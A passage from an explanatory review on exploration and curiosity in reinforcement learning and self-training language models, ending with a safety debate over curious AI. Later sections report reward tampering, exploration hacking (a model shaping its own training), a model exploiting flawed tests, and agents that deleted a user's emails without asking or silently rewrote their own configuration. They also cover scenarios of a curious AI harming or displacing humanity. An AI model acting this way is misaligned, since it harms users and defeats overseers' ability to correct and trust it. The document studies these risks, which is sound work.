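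By the end of training, there was little left to learn from the list. To test the method on new goals, Gaven and colleagues also stopped one agent every 50,000 episodes and replaced all its goals with unseen ones. When the agent was partway through learning to raise carnivores, its estimates carried over to the new goals, and it continued learning about as well as with an expert's groups.

After the first 50,000 episodes, however, the agent had mastered picking things up and growing plants but was making no progress on anything else. The rule then gave no guidance, so the agent had to find its next learnable goal by chance. An agent that picks at random from the list chooses a herbivore goal about 1 time in 140, compared with 1 time in 5 for an agent that picks at random among the expert's five groups.

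### Goals with the most room for improvement

Learning progress is zero for a goal that the agent could learn but has not begun to master. Regret measures how much better the agent could do:

regret = best achievable score − the agent's own score

The table compares these two rules with a third, which favours goals that the agent reaches about half the time. The third rule scores a success rate p as 1 − 2 × |p − ½|.

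| Goal | Success rate, earlier and now | Best achievable | Learning progress | Regret | Closeness to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Partly forgotten | 0.9, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Learnable, no success yet | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Impossible | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

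Only regret selects the skill that the agent has not yet succeeded at. It also gives no weight to the coin toss, which scores highest under the third rule. But calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which the designer usually does not know.

Earlier researchers used regret to design training environments. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, use it to design teammates for an agent that must cooperate with partners it has never met. One of their test games is Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. Training alternates between two phases:

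1. Train a new teammate, together with a partner suited to it, to make the gap between that partner's score and the agent's score as large as possible. The partner's score serves as an estimate of the best achievable one.
2. Train the agent with teammates drawn evenly from every round so far.

Maximizing regret alone can produce teammates that sabotage the game. Suppose a teammate and its own partner score 10. If the teammate cooperates with everyone, the agent might score 7 with it, for a regret of 3. If the teammate ruins the game whenever its partner makes an unfamiliar move, the agent might score 0, for a regret of 10. The agent learns little because nothing it does after the sabotage makes any difference. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close.

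Their remedy is to measure regret from every situation that arises in the game, and to add a reward for how well the best partner could do from there. Once the robot cook has stopped for good, no partner can score, so regret from that point is zero and the added reward is lost. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game with an action that ends the game at a loss. Teammates trained on regret from the start of the game were almost certain to take that action in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while teammates trained with the remedy almost never took it.

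Agents trained this way had the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates in five of six tasks. The exception was a kitchen where each cook can work alone. The most cooperative teammates were not always the best to train with. In one kitchen, agents did best with unfamiliar teammates when the added reward for competence was moderate.

Wang and colleagues call their method open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, because the new teammates are novel and learnable for the agent. The comparison trained every method for the same number of steps and then stopped, so the results don't show whether useful new teammates would eventually have run out. Each round also trains a teammate and its partner from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. The estimate of regret is too low if the partner has not learned to play well.

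### Goals that turn out better than expected

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes choosing goals by a quantity that depends on the agent's own state, so two agents in the same room may choose different goals. Gershman calls any such quantity a subjective function and lists what a good one should do. It should lead the agent to many different goals, do so efficiently, reuse calculations the agent already makes, resist self-deception, and not depend on awkward decisions about how to describe the state. An agent that chose goals only for their reward would fail the first requirement because it would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach.

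The rule Gershman recommends is expected prediction error. For each goal, the agent keeps an estimate V̂(s) of the return it will get from state s. At every step, the prediction error compares what happened with that estimate:

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

When the discounted errors are added up, the intermediate estimates cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. What remains is

expected prediction error = V(s) − V̂(s),

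where V(s) is the return the agent will actually get on average. Suppose the robot's return from trying to open a stiff drawer is 0.8 but its estimate is only 0.3. The expected error is 0.5, which makes the drawer an attractive goal. Once the estimate reaches 0.8, the expected error is zero and the robot moves on, although opening the drawer still earns as much reward as before.

The robot's starting estimate stays constant while it pursues a goal, so the best way to reach that goal is the same as under the ordinary reward. This estimate differs between goals, so it affects which goal the robot chooses.

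Gershman argues that an agent could not easily cheat this rule. If it declared everything rewarding, its estimates would rise to match and the errors would disappear. If it learned slowly on purpose to keep the errors large, it would collect less reward.

Under this rule, if the agent overrates a goal, the expected error is negative, so the agent avoids the goal and never discovers its mistake. Gershman sees a parallel in people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. The agent must also predict its own errors, but if it could do this precisely, it could correct its estimates. In practice, it would need an indirect sign of error, such as recent improvement.

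The rule also does not favour goals that other people would find worthwhile. Gershman gives the world record for visiting pubs, which stands at 46,495, as one example of an arbitrary goal that a person pursued with determination. He expects agents with this rule to keep choosing goals they cannot yet reach, but he has not turned the theory into a practical algorithm, so no experiment has shown how long they would keep exploring.

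### Language models that write their own problems

A language model can keep writing new problems for itself, so its goals need not be fixed in advance. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to propose programming problems and solve them. For each problem, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

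A computer runs each proposed program to obtain the correct answer. It rejects programs that crash, use certain unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice. The process started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The model earns a reward for solving a problem correctly and another for proposing a useful one. Ignoring penalties for badly formatted answers, the proposer's reward is

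- 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and
- 1 − success rate otherwise.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the need for a computer to check the answers. They train two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

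1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. This is the third rule from the earlier table, except that p measures agreement and not success.

The table below shows both rewards without the penalties. The first column is the solver's success rate for Absolute Zero and the share of matching answers for R-Zero.

| Success or agreement | Absolute Zero, exact success rate | Absolute Zero, average over eight attempts | R-Zero |
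|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 | – |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward rises as the solver's success rate falls, but it is zero if every attempt fails. The solver makes only a few attempts at each problem, so the proposer usually gets no reward for a problem that is almost impossible. With eight attempts and a true success rate of p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26 per cent.

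Absolute Zero raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent on programming and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points above the best model of the same size trained on human-written problems. The gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points with Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

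### Whether the problems stay useful

R-Zero's improvement did not last. The table shows average mathematics test scores for three model sizes, measured in billions of parameters. The Solver trains for 15 steps in each round.

| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
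| 4 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model kept improving for longest, but it also declined in the end.

One likely cause is that the answers the Solver learned from became less reliable. VentureBeat reported that as the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

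The reward also doesn't separate hard questions from bad ones. A question such as "Is the number I'm thinking of even?" would split the Solver's answers evenly and earn the Challenger the full reward, much as an agent rewarded for surprise can earn reward by watching a noisy TV. Huang and colleagues keep only questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match, because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. Removing this filter lowered the model's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7, but the filter would still keep the even-number question.

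The questions also became repetitive. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, and the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 42.9, almost back to where it had started. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each new question was equivalent to an earlier one, and the share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent over the run. The repetition penalty in the Challenger's reward kept falling during the same run, which wrongly indicated that the questions were becoming more varied.

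The penalty had two loopholes. It compared questions only within a batch, so the Challenger could reuse questions from earlier rounds. It also compared only their wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counted as different from the same puzzle about cars and wheels.

Li and colleagues closed these loopholes by keeping a memory of earlier questions and comparing how the Solver would have to solve them. A second language model translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and the penalty depends on how similar the programs are. The share of duplicates fell from 59 to 53 per cent. The model's score rose in every round and reached 52.6 in the fifth. Without the memory, it reached only 49.6. The questions also became harder. The Solver from the first round correctly answered 55 per cent of that round's questions but only 41 per cent of the fifth round's.

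The model was still improving when the runs ended, but they lasted only five rounds, or 75 training steps for the Solver. More than half of the new questions were still duplicates by then, so the decline may have been only delayed, not prevented.

Other successors give the models different kinds of problems. Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's own abilities limited earlier systems, so they add tools in *Agent0*. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a Coder that turns proposed problems into images, so a vision model can train without existing images. *LongZero* (2026) applies training without human data to reasoning over long texts.

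*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero but criticizes its reward, which measures the Solver's uncertainty but not whether solving a problem requires a tool or would teach the Solver to use one better. A problem may therefore be suitably difficult but teach a skill other than tool use.

### One goal and no exploration bonus

An agent may explore even if it has only one goal and no rule for choosing others. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), an algorithm in which the agent tries to reach one distant goal without rewards, demonstrations or easier intermediate goals.

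The algorithm gives each state s a list of numbers, ψ(s), and trains these lists so that states that tend to follow one another become similar. The agent chooses actions that should lead to states resembling the goal. If training matches the lists well enough, this is equivalent to maximizing the return from the reward

ψ(s) · ψ(goal),

which is the similarity between the current state and the goal.

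At first, all the lists are almost the same, so every state looks like the goal. When the agent explores a room without finding the goal, training makes the lists for that room's states more distinct from one another. It removes what they all share with the goal, since that doesn't help distinguish them, and the room becomes less attractive than places the agent has not visited. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along its route become more similar to the goal, and the agent repeats the route. The algorithm therefore produces something like an exploration bonus without a designer specifying one.

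Bastankhah and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the lists. When they made the lists for a patch of one room resemble the goal's list, the agent kept visiting that patch, even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided it and found another route. The behaviour doesn't depend on a neural network, because an agent with a table of 16 numbers per state also explored well. But when they replaced the lists with a single similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

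The agent stops exploring when it finds the goal. If the goal is unreachable, the agent eventually covers the whole maze and then wanders at random indefinitely, because every state has become equally unlike the goal. The agent can also miss places. When the researchers initially gave two small patches of a maze lists unlike the goal's, the agent avoided those patches, which would have been a serious mistake if the goal had been there.

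They also compared SGCRL with an agent that received both a reward for reaching the goal and the RND bonus. One room of a maze added a random number to the agent's observation, which tripled the number of possible states to 371. In 300,000 steps, SGCRL visited 36 per cent of these states and the RND agent 91 per cent. Low coverage was better here, because most of the extra states differed only in the noise. Without the noise, SGCRL visited 90 per cent of the maze and the RND agent 82 per cent. SGCRL suits a designer who wants the agent to search for one thing, but not one who wants it to keep investigating after finding it.

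### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, discards the goal and keeps whatever is new. The program maintains a population of policies, runs each one and describes the result with a few numbers, such as where a robot ended up in a maze. A policy's novelty is the average distance between its result and the most similar other results, including those in an archive of earlier ones. The program then copies and varies the most novel policies, whether or not they came close to the maze's exit.

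Novelty search can work better than selecting for progress towards the exit. Suppose a maze has a dead end right next to the exit, and the only route out first leads in the other direction. If the program keeps the robots that finish nearest the exit, they collect in the dead end. Under novelty search, another robot that finishes in the dead end gets very little reward, so the population spreads through the maze until one of the robots happens to get out.

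As with visit counts, the designer has to decide what counts as different. If the program records only where a robot finishes, it treats two robots that reach the same place by different routes as the same, and the search runs out of new results once robots have finished everywhere in the maze. If the program records the angle of every joint throughout the run, the search can keep finding new ways to twitch almost indefinitely.

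### Curiosity about a particular question

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) argues that curiosity should be about a particular question and end once the agent has the answer. Psychologists call this specific curiosity, to distinguish it from looking for stimulation to relieve boredom.

Ady and colleagues give the example of someone reading a detective story who comes across an unexplained splash of dark fluid on a wall. Rereading the sentence about the splash won't explain it. The answer is on the next page, where a waiter says that two clergymen threw soup. Once the reader knows this, there is no reason to reread that page for the answer. The situation that raises a question is therefore different from the one that answers it, and Ady and colleagues say designers of curious machines have sometimes missed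 this distinction.

They want a curious agent to have five properties:

- **Direction:** it acts to find the answer to its question.
- **An end:** it loses interest in that answer once it has it.
- **Voluntary exposure:** it seeks out situations that raise questions.
- **Transience:** it drops a question when something else takes its attention.
- **Long-term learning:** it builds on what it learns and develops lasting preferences, as a reader goes back to a bookshop for another good book.

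One question for the robot might be which lamp the third switch controls. It flips the switch, sees which lamp responds and moves on to another question. A visit-count bonus would still reward it for flipping the same switch again. The robot can keep exploring as long as it finds new questions.

A designer would still have to decide when a question counts as answered. Ady and colleagues describe someone who steps on a floorboard, hears a noise and wonders whether the step caused it. One more step may not settle this, so the person tries several times. If the robot needs too much evidence, it will spend too long on one question, and if it needs too little, it may accept a coincidence as the answer.

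Ady and colleagues found very few experiments that directly tested whether people's curiosity ends once they have the answer. In one, people who saw only a blurred picture reported more curiosity than people who saw the blurred picture and then the clear version.

Ady and colleagues also built a simple agent that moves around a grid without separate episodes. It headed for the targets of its curiosity and gradually learned to prefer the places that made it curious. When it reached a target, that search ended and it could look for another. The grid already contained the places that made the agent curious, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could recognize a good question for itself. Psychologists have competing theories of what makes people curious, and Ady and colleagues say nobody yet knows precisely which situations do.

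## Exploration as the final goal of a capable agent

An agent whose curiosity ends once it finds an answer can still do damage while looking for it. Most of the agents described so far could do little lasting harm because their environments reset after a mistake. When an Atari agent dies, a new game begins, and Go-Explore can reload a saved game. Outside a simulator, there is no saved game to reload, and a more capable agent can do more things that nobody can reverse.

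### Why a thorough explorer tries harmful actions

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible. For a history h_t, let V\*(h_t) be the best expected return from that point on and V^π(h_t) the agent's own, both scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

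V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t grows,

with probability 1. The comparison starts from wherever the agent is now. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore meets the standard if nobody could do better from there.

This guarantee forces the agent to keep trying everything, though it sounds undemanding. Suppose the robot has pulled a lever 50 times and gained nothing. Another possible world matches everything the robot has seen but gives it the maximum reward forever after the 51st pull. If the robot never pulls again, its experience is the same in both worlds, so in the second world it misses that reward forever and the guarantee fails. The same argument applies after 51 pulls or 5,000, and to any sequence of actions that a program could specify. The agent must therefore repeat each such sequence infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

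The argument depends on one assumption about the real world: the agent's prospects never approach the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. It is needed because an agent whose prospects were already at the maximum would lose nothing by ignoring the lever.

Suppose a sequence of actions has a 1 per cent chance of burning the building down each time the agent tries it. The chance that the building is still standing after N attempts is 0.99^N, which is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. If the agent keeps trying forever, a fire is certain unless the opportunity disappears first. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in general, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because losing every opportunity to do so means losing a great deal of ordinary ability.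 The proof applies to any event that would show up in the agent's history, which can include harm to people.

The theorem does not specify when any of this would happen, and it applies to agents guaranteed to become optimal eventually, not to agents rewarded for exploring. An agent rewarded for information gain may run out of things to learn and stop. But two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues single out as having this guarantee explore by maximizing expected information gain, so a reward that makes an agent good at finding evidence does not make it careful. An agent rewarded only for exploring has some reason to protect itself, since it earns nothing after it is destroyed, but it has no such reason to protect anyone else.

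A designer can avoid the theorem's consequences by giving up the guarantee. An agent that experiments only when the expected benefit justifies it, as the caterpillar did, may stop exploring. In one example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that action 1 never gives a reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the first step is worth 0.5875 on the scale above, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so it stops trying. It may miss a better reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the harm exploring can do.

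### A mentor who explores for the agent

Their own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves the exploring to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it believes will earn the most reward or lets the mentor choose. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from deferring, about either the world or the mentor's policy. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a lot forever. Cohen and colleagues proved that its probability of deferring falls to zero and that its expected return ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior includes the mentor's actual policy and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

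The mentor can be bad at the task, as long as they avoid the disaster in question. A supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions would interfere less, but would have to recognize the danger. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not see the risk if an agent proposed one.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, any cell could hold a trap that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored higher on average over 20 runs than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

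However, no human mentor knows every danger. Mentee can also fall into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, because only its exploration is safe. The mentor also limits what Mentee discovers. If the mentor never opens the seventh drawer, Mentee will open it only if it expects a task reward inside, so this approach is better for finding the coin than for surveying the room.

### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

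Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make a powerful AI safe. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). Scott Alexander quotes his reasoning in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk said that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he feared that a system trained to be good could flip into its opposite. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

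Musk added in a 2026 interview that an AI would gain very little by eliminating humanity, perhaps a few more robots much like those it already had, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that extinction is irreversible. It permanently destroys a source of information, so an agent that values information should hesitate to destroy anything it has not finished studying. That hesitation could last if the agent is patient and there is always more to learn about people. Musk called the proposal "the best thing I can come up with" and did not present it as a guarantee.

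### Interesting to study is not the same as safe

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that people would have to be more interesting than everything else an AI could make from the same resources, not just more interesting than rocks. If identical robots are dull, the AI could build varied ones. Mowshowitz also distinguishes observing interesting things from understanding the universe, two goals that Musk treats as one. An AI with the goal of understanding the universe could simplify it to make it easier to understand, and humanity's future would be easiest to understand if humanity went nowhere.

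Even if the AI keeps people, it may not treat them well. Alexander compares them to fruit flies, which rarely benefit from scientists' interest in them. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and learn the rest from simulations. Avoiding irreversible changes would not prevent most of this, because an agent can preserve a species and still experiment on its members.

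Interest can also run out. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of contented rats, saw what happened and went back to other experiments. Rewards for learning fade in the same way. Alexander also anticipates that a reward for surprise would favour random noise over people. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something people find dull.

Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders to one with curiosity as its own goal. The owner of an obedient AI could order it to be maximally curious and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its own goal might not stop. An AI that follows orders is also useful now, so developers can find its faults before it becomes very capable. Alexander still calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it is not the whole plan for safety. He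 also notes that if a trained goal can flip to its opposite, as some fear, a curious AI could become one that prefers moon rocks to people.

### Later statements from Musk and his companies

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In its share prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the company describes its Grok models as part of a mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe through "truth-seeking artificial intelligence". The AI division's own page, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, gives its mission as building tools that help researchers. On this description people do the understanding, so the plan no longer depends on the AI finding them interesting.

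Musk has since described another source of values. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), he told SpaceX staff in August 2026 that Grok would train on their work and that they should think of themselves as its parents. He expected the model to inherit their thoughts and beliefs. This hope relies on imitation and would need its own evidence.

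Musk has also said that people will not stay in control of AI. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, a hostile account of a report by The Information, writes that he told employees that uncontrollable AI is inevitable and that SpaceX must therefore build it first. Landymore asks why it would matter who builds something that nobody can control. Possibly it matters because the builder still influences the AI's values before losing control, and Musk said something similar in the interview. But if the builder will lose control, the choice of values is more important and a mistake in them is harder to correct.

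### What curiosity leaves out

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI that would learn the way brains do, thinks a capable learner may need a curiosity drive, but he does not expect curiosity to make it care about people. In his account, human kindness depends on separate social drives, such as the pleasure people take in a friend's happiness or in the approval of people they admire. An AI that had curiosity but not these social drives could become very competent without coming to care about anyone.

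Byrnes also doubts that searching over reward functions would solve this. If every reward in the set leads to a dangerous agent, no method of choosing among them will help. Bailey's evolving rewards had a simple version of this limit.

### An agent may not come to value its reward

A designer who wanted a maximally curious AI might not get one, because training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its actual aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, which would leave no atoms to be uncertain about.

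Byrnes similarly distinguishes the reward from the agent's learned estimate of what is good. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would trigger the brain's reward. They act on their learned estimate, so they never receive that reward. An agent trained on an exploration reward could likewise come to value opening doors, moving about or the reward signal itself. In the last case, it would have a motive for reward tampering. The curiosity-trained Mario agent may simply have learned to run to the right.

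Truth-seeking raises the same difficulty. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This followed a written instruction, not a reward, so it is weak evidence about what an exploration reward would do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

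An agent's motives can differ from the reward it was trained on, so an exploration reward may not produce an agent that explores regardless of the harm it causes. For the same reason, a designer cannot count on the reward to produce an agent that preserves people because it finds them interesting.

### Exploring motives during training

What an agent tries during training affects which motives the reward can strengthen. Suppose a robot might open a drawer either to help its owner or to look for something it can use against its owner. It earns the same reward either way. Training strengthens whatever produced the action, which can include the motive. The reward can strengthen the helpful motive only if the robot sometimes acts on it during training. If the robot acts on both motives, the reward doesn't favor either, so the mixture it started with may largely determine the result.

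Some safety researchers want to shape the motives that language models try out, as well as their actions. They argue that developers already have commercial reasons to improve the search for successful actions but less reason to care why a model takes them. One method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable. Anthropic found that such prompts changed how a model behaved in other situations even when its behaviour in training stayed the same. Because the model can still earn a high reward, training puts less pressure on it to get round the method.

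The experiments do not separate a change of motive from other effects of the prompt. A model might also learn to describe good motives while acting on different ones. A model that understands its own training could also choose what to try to influence how training changes it. This is called exploration hacking.

### Creativity and control in open-ended systems

An open-ended system adds a further difficulty, because checking its behaviour and apparent motives once does not cover the new behaviour it will produce later. In 2020, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described the underlying tension. Designers who steer an open-ended search loosely cannot say what it will produce, but steering it tightly loses discoveries that they could not have specified. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar behaviour involves a similar trade-off. Ecoffet and colleagues asked researchers to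 find out whether the creativity of such systems can be controlled predictably, and suggested that artificial life, a field with long experience of open-ended evolution, could help.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, based on novelty and learnability for an observer, and add a measure of harm. The estimated risk of an artefact A is

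R_t(A) = E[harm of A | what the observer knows at time t],

and A counts as acceptably safe if R_t(A) is at most some threshold ε. A safety check fails over time if one artefact is below the threshold and a later one is above it.

Novelty alone does not imply such a failure. The robot's tower may surprise a naive observer more each day while still being too small to hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their similar condition for misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability. It does follow that evidence from early artefacts becomes a poorer guide to later ones.

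The examples come from OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another reportedly set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both cases are evidence about agents that run for a long time and alter their own instructions, as an open-ended agent probably would, but neither involved a reward for novelty.

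Sheth and colleagues ask for dedicated research on evaluation, technical safeguards and governance before large-scale deployment, and for oversight that adapts as the system changes. A single test after training would not be enough. Repeated testing is also limited when harm is irreversible, because it has to detect the first artefact above the threshold before anyone uses it, using only evidence from earlier artefacts that were safe.
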